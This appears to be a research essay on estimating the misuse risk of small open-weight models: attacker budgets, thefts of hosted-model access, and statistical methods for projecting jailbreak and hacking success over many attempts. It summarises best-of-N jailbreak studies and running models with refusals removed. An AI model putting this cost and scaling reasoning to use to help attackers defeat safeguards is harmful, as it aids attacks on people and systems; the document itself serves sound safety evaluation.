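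Repetition alone is also an inefficient way to show that a model will never solve a task. If an evaluator makes as many attempts as the attacker will and every one fails, the 95% confidence upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is still 95%. Lowering that bound to 10% takes about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will make, or roughly 8,500 for an attacker who makes 300.

Evaluators can learn more from a failure by adding help in stages: first the whole codebase, then the right file, then the right function, then a hint. If a model fails alone but succeeds with a small hint, it may occasionally come up with the hint itself, so more attempts may raise its chance of success. If it fails even with the hint, it probably lacks the skill. On the OpenBSD flaw, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B failed even when given both the function and a hint. This is the strongest evidence in the Mythos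 dispute that some tasks are beyond small models however many attempts they get, but each model had only one attempt.

For long attacks, the step at which each run ends can help to distinguish a barrier from bad luck. If GLM-5.2 had the same chance of getting through every step of AISI's network, an average of 11 steps would imply a chance of about 92% per step and a complete attack in about 8% of runs. Ten runs would include no complete attack 45% of the time, and a success would cost about $600. The average could also be 11 if the model cannot do step 12, but then no amount of spending would produce a complete attack. Runs would end at many different steps in the first case but cluster at step 12 in the second. An evaluator who saw that cluster could start new runs just after step 12 to see whether it is the only obstacle.

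Such tests are cheap for small models when the task is to analyse code. At the prices Fort lists for gpt-oss-20b, 1,000 attempts at the OpenBSD function, each with 10,000 tokens of output, would cost little more than a dollar. When AISLE, Semgrep and clearbluejar tested models on the two Mythos flaws, they gave no model more than 18 tries at the same task.

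## How much lone actors, criminal groups and states can spend

Whether a real attacker would make 18 attempts or 18,000 depends partly on money, and researchers' assumptions about attackers' budgets differ by a factor of millions. Wei and colleagues allowed less than $36 for 36 tasks, or about a dollar each. Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure computing budget. Brown, who wants developers to account for realistic high-compute use, has suggested that a state might spend more than $10 million on a single task.

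These figures serve different purposes. Wei and colleagues picked a small sum to show how much even that would buy. OpenAI's imagined attacker would spend the money largely on training the model further, which would help with every later task. Only Brown's figure describes what someone might spend on running a model on one problem. An evaluator therefore can't simply pick one of them as the attacker's budget, and has to ask how much money particular attackers have and what else they could do with it.

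### A scale made for stealing weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, offers a ready-made scale. It sorts hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5:

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, or better hackers making untargeted attacks | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
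| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, or capable groups on low-priority attacks | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
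| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND built the scale to help AI companies protect their weights from thieves. It deliberately combines funding, skill, staff and infrastructure, so each class of attacker has everything the class below it has. This suits a break-in at a well-defended company, where money achieves little without skill. With a downloaded model, either is more useful alone, because a rich amateur can buy thousands of attempts and an expert with no money can get more out of each attempt.

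How much of these budgets could go on inference also depends on whether they have to cover salaries. Paying 100 people $100,000 each for a year would use all of the $10 million for an OC4 operation, but the whole sum could go on inference if the state pays its staff separately.

RAND treated running a stolen model as the easy part, at a cost of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. That is almost nothing for one question, but a run of 100 million tokens could cost up to $500. At that price, an attacker in the lowest class could afford two runs.

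Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapted the scale to the theft of research know-how. They kept the budgets but added six attack methods and had experts re-rate what each class of attacker could do. Adapting the scale to inference would take similar work, because it does not show how much each class could achieve with a given model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a coarser scheme with three classes. The top class is the most capable states, the middle class is other capable states, the companies that sell to them and organised crime, and the bottom class is novices, hacktivists and opportunists. Unlike RAND's scheme, it also includes a rating of intent. Evaluators need to consider intent as well as budget, because many people who could afford a thousand attempts would never try.

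### Lone actors

In RAND's two lowest classes, a person working alone has a budget of $1,000 to $10,000. The ten second-hand chips that were enough for every campaign in Puri's study cost only thousands of dollars, which fits that range. Many people already own a gaming computer that can run a small model, so they would pay only for electricity, though they would have to wait for the output.

A home computer that generates 50 tokens per second needs 23 days to generate 100 million. In three weeks, it could generate enough for about 36 of AISI's 2.5-million-token attempts. If it draws 400 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, generating 100 million tokens costs about $33. The actual time and cost would be lower, because models process input faster than they generate output and a computer can run several attempts at once. Still, AISI put the list price of a 100-million-token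 run with the much larger DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19, so someone who insists on privacy may pay more than someone who rents, and wait much longer.

For some attackers, $1,000 is a lot of money. Most salaried employees of Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month in 2021, according to leaked chats reviewed by Krebs on Security (2022). Someone earning that much might spend a month's pay on a cause or a grudge, but would want to see results before spending another.

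### Criminal groups

The same leak shows a large gang's finances in unusual detail. A Ukrainian researcher published more than 168,000 of Conti's messages, written between June 2020 and February 2022. *Money Over Morals* (2023) labels all 666 Bitcoin addresses in the messages and traces the payments. It counts $31.2 million in expenses, including at least $21.9 million in salaries. It also counts $104.4 million in ransoms, about a quarter of which probably went to Conti's predecessor, Ryuk.

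The expenses average about $19 million a year over the 20 months of messages. README's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* reports a lower estimate of $6 million a year. The higher figure may include money that reached employees' wallets from elsewhere. The ransom total overstates what Conti could spend, because the hackers who carried out the attacks took a share. Conti most often kept 20% of a ransom in the cases where the researchers could see how it was divided.

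Either estimate would cover a $1 million computing project, but Conti spread its spending across attacks on thousands of organisations. If it attacked 1,000 a year, its total costs, including wages, were between $6,000 and $19,000 per victim.

Income per victim suggests a similar sum. Ransomware gangs took about $820 million in 2025, and the research company Chainalysis expects that total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is slightly below the billion dollars a year that Wei cited as a motive for heavy spending. Only 28% of victims paid, and the median payment was $59,565. If every victim who paid had paid the median, a gang could have expected about $16,700 per victim. The true average is probably higher, because a few ransoms are very large.

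A criminal gang can justify spending thousands of dollars on computing to attack an ordinary victim, but not hundreds of thousands. It would have reason to spend $1 million on an exploit it could use against many victims, or on attacking a single victim able to pay many times that amount. Ryuk's opening ransom demands ranged from $600,000 to $10 million.

Rich criminal groups do not always manage to spend their money. Krebs on Security found that staff at the ransomware gang Conti asked for overdue server and software payments several times a week. In March 2021, the fund for these bills was $1,240 short. The gang also once forgot to renew an internet domain, and an employee thought it had probably lost control of infected machines as a result. It had trouble keeping programmers too. An evaluator who assumes that a group worth tens of millions of dollars will run a million-dollar inference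 project without such problems may be overestimating it.

The typical gang is also getting smaller. The Record reports that police action against the large groups has split the business into many independent operations, often with badly made software. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but their total income grew little, if at all. If this trend continues, OC2 may describe more of organised cybercrime than OC3 does.

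### Computing that somebody else pays for

An attacker's own wealth matters less if someone else pays for the inference. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that in February 2026 a thief used a stolen key to Google's Gemini models to run up $82,314 in charges over two days. The victim was a company of three developers in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month. At AISI's prices, the same sum would pay for 1,789 runs of 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 or about 69,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the charges were for Gemini's text and image models, and there is no evidence that the thief used them to hack anyone.

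Security researchers call the theft of access to hosted AI models "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that it could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. One victim owed $30,000 after three hours, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert. These figures are charges to victims, so they show how much computing thieves can get but not how much they would have bought.

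Sysdig also found thieves selling the access to people banned by AI companies and to buyers in sanctioned countries, so an attacker who can't steal an account can buy access to a stolen one. Attackers can also get access without theft. Google's threat report from 2026 describes some who register accounts automatically and use up one free trial after another.

Stolen computing tends not to last. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a victim's post on Google's developer forum, describes a loss of about $6,000 in 40 minutes on April 28, 2026, before Google's systems suspended the project. A single 100-million-token run would have to process about 42,000 tokens per second to finish in 40 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network took more than 15 hours. A stolen key is better suited to hundreds of short attempts at once than to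 one long run, unless the attacker saves the model's progress and continues with another key.

The type of stolen account also matters. An attacker using a stolen key to a hosted model is still subject to the provider's filters and logs, while one with a stolen cloud account that can rent chips could run an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The cloud company would see that the chips were in use but would not see the conversation. Even so, theft changes the assessment of small models less than that of large ones, because an attacker who can already buy 840 runs for $1,000 has less need to steal.

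### States

Brown's $10 million is well within a state's means. It is half a percent of the roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea's hackers stole in 2025, which was 59% of the total stolen worldwide, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025). RAND reports that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and judges that the leading states could each carry out more than 100 operations of the $10 million class a year.

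Whether a state would spend that much on inference depends on what it could buy instead. A source told Axios that a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid prices up. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. A state that can buy what it needs for $500,000 has little reason to spend 20 times as much looking for an equivalent.

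It might still do so if nobody is selling a flaw in the system it wants to attack, or if it doesn't trust the seller. It could also reuse whatever it found in the search. But RAND points out that states stockpile such tools, so one more attack costs them far less than the full cost of developing it. A state that already has a suitable exploit may not need a model's help to find another.

States are also the attackers least likely to depend on a small open-weight model. In its outlook to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the money, training data and expertise to get the most out of AI in advanced operations. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open-source models. A state that can spend $10 million on one task can run the largest open-weight models, and perhaps train its own.

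These estimates are least certain for the most capable attackers. RAND's experts agreed much more about what the three lower classes of attacker could do than about the two higher ones. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

All three groups already use AI in their attacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes a hacktivist with stolen keys, several individuals who wanted money and a state spy. Each sustained a campaign against several victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled people. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. This weakens RAND's scale for this purpose, because the scale assumes that skill and staff rise with money.

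Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers increasingly used AI for reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malware. Google's later report describes attackers moving towards agents that carry out attacks by themselves.

Evidence about volume is much harder to find. One case involved more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, according to PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*, though the aim was to copy the model's reasoning, not to attack anyone with it. If each exchange took 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the total was 100 million to 1 billion tokens, about as many as one to ten runs on AISI's cyber range use. That many tokens would have cost about $1 to $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

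One person ran the print-server campaign of August 2026 with a cheap open-weight model, and could have done so on a budget in RAND's lowest classes. None of these cases shows anyone spending $1 million on inference for one target. But developers' reports cover only their own services, so they provide more evidence about hosted models than about open-weight models, whose release can't be undone.

### From dollars to attempts

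The table shows how many whole runs of 100 million tokens each budget buys at AISI's July 2026 prices, about $46 per run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each number of runs, it also shows the lowest success rate per run that would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success, if the runs were independent and the attacker could keep retrying.

| Budget | Runs with GLM-5.2 | Success rate needed | Runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro | Success rate needed |
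|---|---|---|---|---|
| $36 | 0 | – | 30 | 9.5% |
| $1,000 | 21 | 13% | 840 | 0.36% |
| $10,000 | 217 | 1.4% | 8,403 | 0.036% |
| $1 million | 21,739 | 0.014% | 840,336 | 0.00036% |
| $10 million | 217,391 | 0.0014% | 8.4 million | 0.000036% |

The choice of model changes the number of runs an attacker can afford by a factor of 39, while raising the budget from $1,000 to $10,000 changes it by a factor of 10. Using the wrong token price can therefore distort an evaluator's estimate more than misjudging the attacker's budget tenfold.

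If shorter attempts, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, are enough for the task, $1,000 buys about 870 of them with GLM-5.2 and 33,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model is small, and a small one should cost no more to run than DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI based its figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, and it warns that real costs may vary.

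The bottom rows probably exaggerate what the money buys, because a model that makes a million attempts at one task will repeat itself. The exponent *α* in OpenAI's formula for gpt-oss-120b allows for this. With an illustrative *α* of 0.5, the 840 DeepSeek runs that cost $1,000 count as 29 independent runs, and the 840,336 that cost $1 million count as 917, so a thousand times the money buys about 32 times as many independent runs. With any *α* below 1, a state's advantage over a lone actor in independent runs is proportionally smaller than its advantage in budget.

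### Skill, time and exposure

More computing can replace some of an attacker's skill. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a joint blog post by NCSC and AISI staff put the cost of a full attempt at the cyber range at about £65 and argued that attackers were increasingly limited by funding rather than expertise. AISI researchers led by Linus Folkerts found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau and no additional skill needed from the attacker.

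On a cyber range, experts have already built the network, set the goal and provided a way to check whether the model reached it. Real attackers have to do this setup themselves, which was the larger expense in Epoch AI's Firefox study, and then separate the real findings from the false ones. Money makes up for a lack of skill while the model runs, but much less so during setup or when checking the findings.

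Spending a large budget also takes time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's pace on Zero Energy, 100 million tokens take about 21 hours. To spend $1 million within a month, an attacker would have to keep about 640 runs going at once with GLM-5.2, or about 25,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A provider would probably notice a customer doing this, and few criminal groups could house the hardware to do it themselves.

Paying for computing also leaves traces. Conti's employees sent much of their pay to cryptocurrency exchanges that check customers' identities. *Money Over Morals* identifies this as a chance for police to trace them and seize funds. Puri argues that account closures by OpenAI have made small offline models more attractive to criminals. An attacker who runs a model offline gives up rented computing and has to rely on a slow home computer.

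### What else the money would buy

A rational attacker will not spend more on inference than the cheapest other way to get the same result. Criminal markets give some idea of where that limit lies:

| Alternative | Price | Same money in GLM-5.2 runs | Same money in DeepSeek V4-Pro runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a network that someone else has broken into | $439 on average | 9 | 368 |
| A month of an ordinary Conti employee's work | $1,000–$2,000 | 21–43 | 840–1,680 |
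| A month of a good Conti programmer's work | $5,000–$10,000 | 108–217 | 4,201–8,403 |
| A zero-day flaw | $50,000–$100,000 | 1,086–2,173 | 42,016–84,033 |

The first price comes from the security company Darkweb IQ, as reported by The Record. It has fallen from about $1,400 since 2023 because sellers have flooded the market. An attacker who would accept access to any company has no good reason to spend $1,000 on inference to break in, but one who wants a particular company may find no access for sale. The Conti wages date from 2021, and the gang's chats show that it struggled to find people willing to work for that pay.

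A loner might reasonably pay more for inference than a gang would, because hiring a hacker or buying a software flaw takes contacts and trust in strangers who may be thieves or police. A downloaded model requires neither. For biological weapons, there is no comparable market to limit what an attacker would spend on inference, and one who can't recruit an expert may have no alternative to the model.

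### Which attacker to assume

One reason to plan for the richest plausible attacker is that a release can't be undone. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations, so their study gave the attacker OpenAI's own best training methods. But an attacker who can make 200,000 attempts will eventually succeed with almost any model whose success rate is above zero. A test that assumes such an attacker may reject nearly every model, including ones that make no difference to a state with better tools.

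Evaluators who plan for the most numerous attackers focus on the people whose abilities a small model is most likely to change. But they can understate the danger if they consider these attackers one at a time. Ten thousand people with $1,000 each have $10 million between them. If one success by anyone would be a disaster, their attempts add up in much the same way as a state's.

A weighted mix counts all of them. For each class, the evaluator estimates how many attackers would try, how much the model raises their chance of success and how much damage a success would do:

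added harm = sum over classes of (number who try) × (chance with the model − chance without it) × (damage per success)

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 0.1% of runs, each run costs $46, and attackers can check each result and retry as often as their budget allows.

| Attacker | Budget | Number who try | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Added successes |
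|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | $1,000 | 1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 21 |
| Criminal groups | $1 million | 20 | 50% | Nearly 100% | 10 |
| States | $10 million | 2 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 0 |

An evaluator who asks whether the richest attacker could succeed with the model would reject it, while one who asks what the model adds for that attacker would approve it, because it adds nothing. An evaluator who considers only one lone actor sees a 2% chance of success and may also approve the model, although a thousand such people would carry out 21 more successful attacks with it. If a criminal group's attack does ten times as much damage as a lone actor's, criminal groups account for most of the added harm.

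The result is just as sensitive to the price of a run. At $1.19 per run, each lone actor could make 840 attempts and would have a 57% chance of success, so the model would add about 570 successes. So for small models, the low price of inference and the number of people who might try matter more than the size of a state's budget.

Nobody knows the values that go into the weighted formula, least of all how many people would try, and a developer could choose ones that favour release. But an evaluator who uses the formula at least has to write the values down. The evaluator can also assume a different attacker in each field, such as the novices in OpenAI's biology threshold.

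For small open-weight models, $10,000 per task is a defensible starting point for an attacker's inference budget when the attacker can check results and retry. It is the top of RAND's range for a person working alone, close to what an ordinary ransomware victim is worth to an attacker, and well below the price of a zero-day. Assuming $1 million is justified for tasks whose results an attacker could reuse against thousands of victims, or whose success would be catastrophic. However, spending even $10,000 on each of AISI's 70 short hacking tasks would cost an evaluator $700,000 for a single model.

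## Whether results at large budgets can be predicted from cheap tests

Few evaluators can spend $10,000 on each task, and none can spend the $10 million that a state might, so they have to test at a small budget and project the results at a larger one. Cerruti argues for this in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*. Projections have worked well when attempts are independent and the model has already had some successes. They are much less reliable for very rare successes and for single long runs.

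### Why an average improves more slowly than a single task

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that the task is still unsolved after *k* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially. The average of this chance across a benchmark falls more slowly because *p* varies from task to task. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and after that the decline depends on how many very hard tasks are left.

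A Beta distribution is a common way to describe how success rates vary. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). When *a* is small, many tasks have success rates close to zero. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*k* over the distribution gives

share unsolved = Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *k*) / (Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *k*)) ≈ *C* × *k*^(−*a*)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and *C* is the constant Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*). The approximation holds for large *k*. After *k* attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/*k*, and the share of tasks with a success rate below a small value *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^*a*.

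With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4.5, the mean success rate is 10%, but about 23% of tasks have a rate below 1%. The model solves about 80% of the tasks within 100 attempts, whereas it would solve nearly all of them if every task had a 10% rate.

| Attempts per task | Every task at 10% | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 5% of tasks impossible, the rest varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 46% |
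| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% | 79% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 91% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

In the last column, 5% of the tasks are impossible for the model, and its success rates on the others follow Beta(0.57, 4.845), which keeps the overall mean at 10%. Up to 100 attempts, the last two columns differ by about a percentage point, too little to detect on a benchmark of 100 or 200 tasks. After 10,000 attempts, 2% of tasks remain unsolved in the second-to-last column and 6% in the last. The result at a large budget depends on the hardest tasks, and a small sample contains almost no information about them.

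The choice between the two also affects what an evaluator can conclude about a single task. If a model has failed a dangerous task 100 times, Beta(0.5, 4.5) gives it a 69% chance of solving the task at least once in the next 1,000 attempts, or 56% if 5% of tasks are impossible. Both figures depend on the model's results on other tasks, so they are useful only if the dangerous task resembles those.

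A model's average success rate on a single attempt can be a misleading guide to how many problems it will solve over many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma-2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. It succeeded on 0.02% of single attempts and solved 7.1% of the problems at least once. If its chance of success had been 0.02% per attempt on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them.

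### Fitting a curve or fitting the tasks

Brown and colleagues used the formula exp(*a* × *k*^(−*b*)), which Wei and colleagues later used, to model the share of problems solved. Here *a* and *b* are not the Beta parameters. They took up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and programming. But they fitted each curve to all of its data, so a close fit shows that the formula can describe the results but doesn't test whether it can predict them. Even with all the data, the formula fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on formal proofs. They had no curve to fit for the eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters) on competitive programming, because none of these models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

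*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained why such curves appear, using results from Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with repeated attempts, as expected, but the average across problems followed a power law because enough problems had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its jailbreak curve rose faster than any power law because the attempts eventually succeeded on every request, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average improvement.

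They therefore estimated the distribution of success rates first and derived the power law's exponent from it. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. On real data, they could show only that the two methods roughly agreed when both used all the data.

Extrapolating a straight line on a log-log plot can fail because the early part of the curve may have a different slope from the rest. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is 0.9/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.1. This share falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. A line through those two points predicts 0.5% after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 5%. The second term, which represents the hard tasks, barely affects the early slope.

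*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with Schaeffer's, describes this issue and a second one, which is that the errors along a pass@k curve are related because all its points come from the same attempts. The paper's estimator counts successes and attempts on each problem, finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely, and calculates pass@k from it. The method also assigns each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems have little effect on the result at large *k*.

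They tested it on programming, mathematics and jailbreak benchmarks of 100 to 200 problems, using 10,000 recorded attempts per problem as the ground truth. In one comparison, they applied each method to 10,000 samples in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, to predict success rates for larger numbers of attempts. The new estimator was the most accurate, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%, and Schaeffer and colleagues' method underestimated them at large *k*.

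The estimator has limits that matter for misuse. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker whose agent learns from its failures. Testing with 10,000 attempts per problem also cannot check its predictions for success rates below about one in 10,000. In a synthetic test, Kazdan and colleagues made half the tasks easy and half impossible. With too few attempts at the impossible tasks, the estimator treated them as hard but possible and predicted too many successes.

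### How large the errors are

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the clearest error figures. They also fit a Beta distribution, but they start from the measured success rate after *n* attempts, *R*(*n*), and use only the fitted *a* to extend it to *N* attempts:

*R*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *R*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*

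In one study, researchers made 100 attempts to get a forbidden answer to each of 159 harmful requests, then predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge, their predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the pass@k formula, was off by 12 points on average and never overestimated the success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model and one of the two targets, the researchers' method had an average error of about 1.2 points.

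Its remaining errors were mostly in the unsafe direction. It underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 combinations and overestimated it in two. Its worst forecast was 83%, when the true rate was 89%.

These are good results for a tenfold projection, but they concern refusals rather than skill, and every combination reached at least 72% after 1,000 attempts. A small model attempting a dangerous task may have no successes in its first 100 attempts, which leaves the method very little data to fit.

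An evaluator can also reverse the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need:

*N* = *n* × ((1 − *R*(*n*)) / (1 − target))^(1/*a*)

If a model solves 80% of tasks within 100 attempts and the exponent *a* is 0.5, it needs about 40,000 attempts per task to solve 99%. It needs about 15,000 if *a* is 0.6 and about 179,000 if *a* is 0.4, so a small difference in the exponent can change the estimated budget by a factor of 12. Feng and colleagues published three checks of this formula. They used 200 attempts to predict thresholds that turned out to be 223, 320 and 484, so the checks provide little evidence about projections to tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI's figure of 367 attempts for gpt-oss-120b is a similar estimate.

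There is less evidence about agents, which take many steps in each attempt, but data from Brown and colleagues allow a rough check. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a large open-weight model, as an agent on real software problems. It solved 15.9% with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. Their formula, fitted to the first two figures, predicts 64% for 250 attempts, and a Beta distribution fitted to the same figures predicts 57%.

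This fiftyfold projection is encouraging, but projecting results in a real evaluation would be harder. Brown and colleagues estimated the first two figures from 250 attempts per problem. An evaluator who had made only five attempts per problem would have much noisier estimates.

### Forecasting a failure that has not happened yet

A test with no successes can still contain information if the evaluator can measure how close the model came. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to ask how dangerous the most effective of many prompts would be. For each test prompt, they calculated the probability *p* that the model would give a particular harmful answer. This number is above zero even if the model never gives that answer during the test. They then converted it to a score:

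ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives the score that about one prompt in *n* should exceed. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reason to expect this relationship to be roughly linear.

Tests of the method used closed Claude models of undisclosed size, with up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, and 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of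 at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues did not test projections beyond three orders of magnitude, and they gave no uncertainty estimates. They also assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt.

A later test on small models was less favourable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same forecast to 11 open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050 others.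 The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it covered only eight times as many prompts.

They attribute such errors to chance, a tail that curves away from the fitted line, and rare kinds of prompt missing from the test. In one experiment, unusually effective prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the 44 scores cannot account for a kind of prompt missing from the test, and attackers deliberately look for such prompts.

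Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a simple agent that has to avoid traps as it moves around a grid. Layouts with many traps were so rare that most test sets contained none, and the forecast again missed the worst cases. Training the agent to be more predictable cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14. That could help a developer who controls the finished model, but anyone who fine-tunes released weights could change the tail again.

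### Why one long run is harder to project

An evaluator can use a known rule to predict the success rate over many repeated attempts from the success rate of a single attempt, but there is no such rule for predicting the result of a run that lasts ten times as long. In the longer run, the agent may reach a stage it never reached in the short runs, so the short runs contain no data about what it would do there.

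A token limit can also lead evaluators to underestimate how many tokens a task needs. When the limit stops a run, the evaluator learns only that a success would have taken longer, if it came at all (statisticians call such a result right-censored). Suppose six of ten runs succeed after an average of 4 million tokens and the limit stops the other four at 10 million. The average for all ten would be 6.4 million even if the other four were about to succeed, so averaging only the successes gives too low a figure. This error is largest for the longest tasks, which matter most, because they are the most likely to reach the limit. Similarly, the roughly constant gain per doubling that AISI found may not hold outside the range it tested.

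*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) offers a partial solution. Before each task, its method predicts an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. The method stops some runs early to save money and gives extra weight to the ones it lets finish. For example, a run that had a one-in-four chance of being allowed to finish counts four times. On software, information-retrieval and instruction-following tasks, the method's bounds were tighter than those of a calibrated baseline, and the share that held was closer to the target.

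An upper bound gives a budget that would probably be enough for an attacker. To claim that an attacker with a certain budget would fail, an evaluator needs a lower bound. The tasks in that study were also ordinary work, and dangerous tasks may be much harder for the agent.

Another approach is to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests this by cutting runs off at 5% to 20% of their budget and asking language models to predict a range for the best score at later points. Some forecasters are given only the score curve, while others are also told which agent, scaffold and hardware produced it. The main error measure does not work for runs whose best score never improves after the cut, so the study reports them separately. A test of a small model on dangerous tasks could consist mostly of such runs.

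Asking the agent itself for a prediction is less promising. *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents usually underestimate how much of their budget the rest of a task will take. Agents that solved more tasks were not necessarily better at predicting whether they would finish. Their predictions were still useful for stopping hopeless runs early, which saved a lot of compute and rarely ended a run that would have succeeded.

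A flat stretch in the curve may come from the test's rules. McFadyen and colleagues, who tested only closed models, ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. When models got no feedback, this rule ended 92–100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, long before most had used all their tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs without feedback used all their tokens. The curve might rise again with a different prompt or scaffold if it is flat because models repeat themselves, or with more time if it is flat because of a time limit.

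A flat curve does not show how capable a model is. On AISI's 32-step network, Claude Mythos Preview and the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 both levelled off, but Mythos Preview did so at a high score.

The best way to use an inference budget can also change as the budget grows. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the tokens among ten short runs beat a single long run only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting was better from about 219,000 tokens. An evaluator who compared the two strategies at a small budget and assumed the better one would stay better could underestimate what an attacker with a larger budget would achieve by switching.

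### What a projection should report

An evaluator who publishes a projection should first report the number of tasks tested, the attempts at each one, the token limit and why runs ended, and then state what the projection assumes about the hardest tasks. A Beta distribution that allows for some impossible tasks can fit the same data as one that doesn't, so the evaluator should publish both projections. A simple check is to fit the method to the first 10 of 100 attempts and see how well it predicts the other 90.

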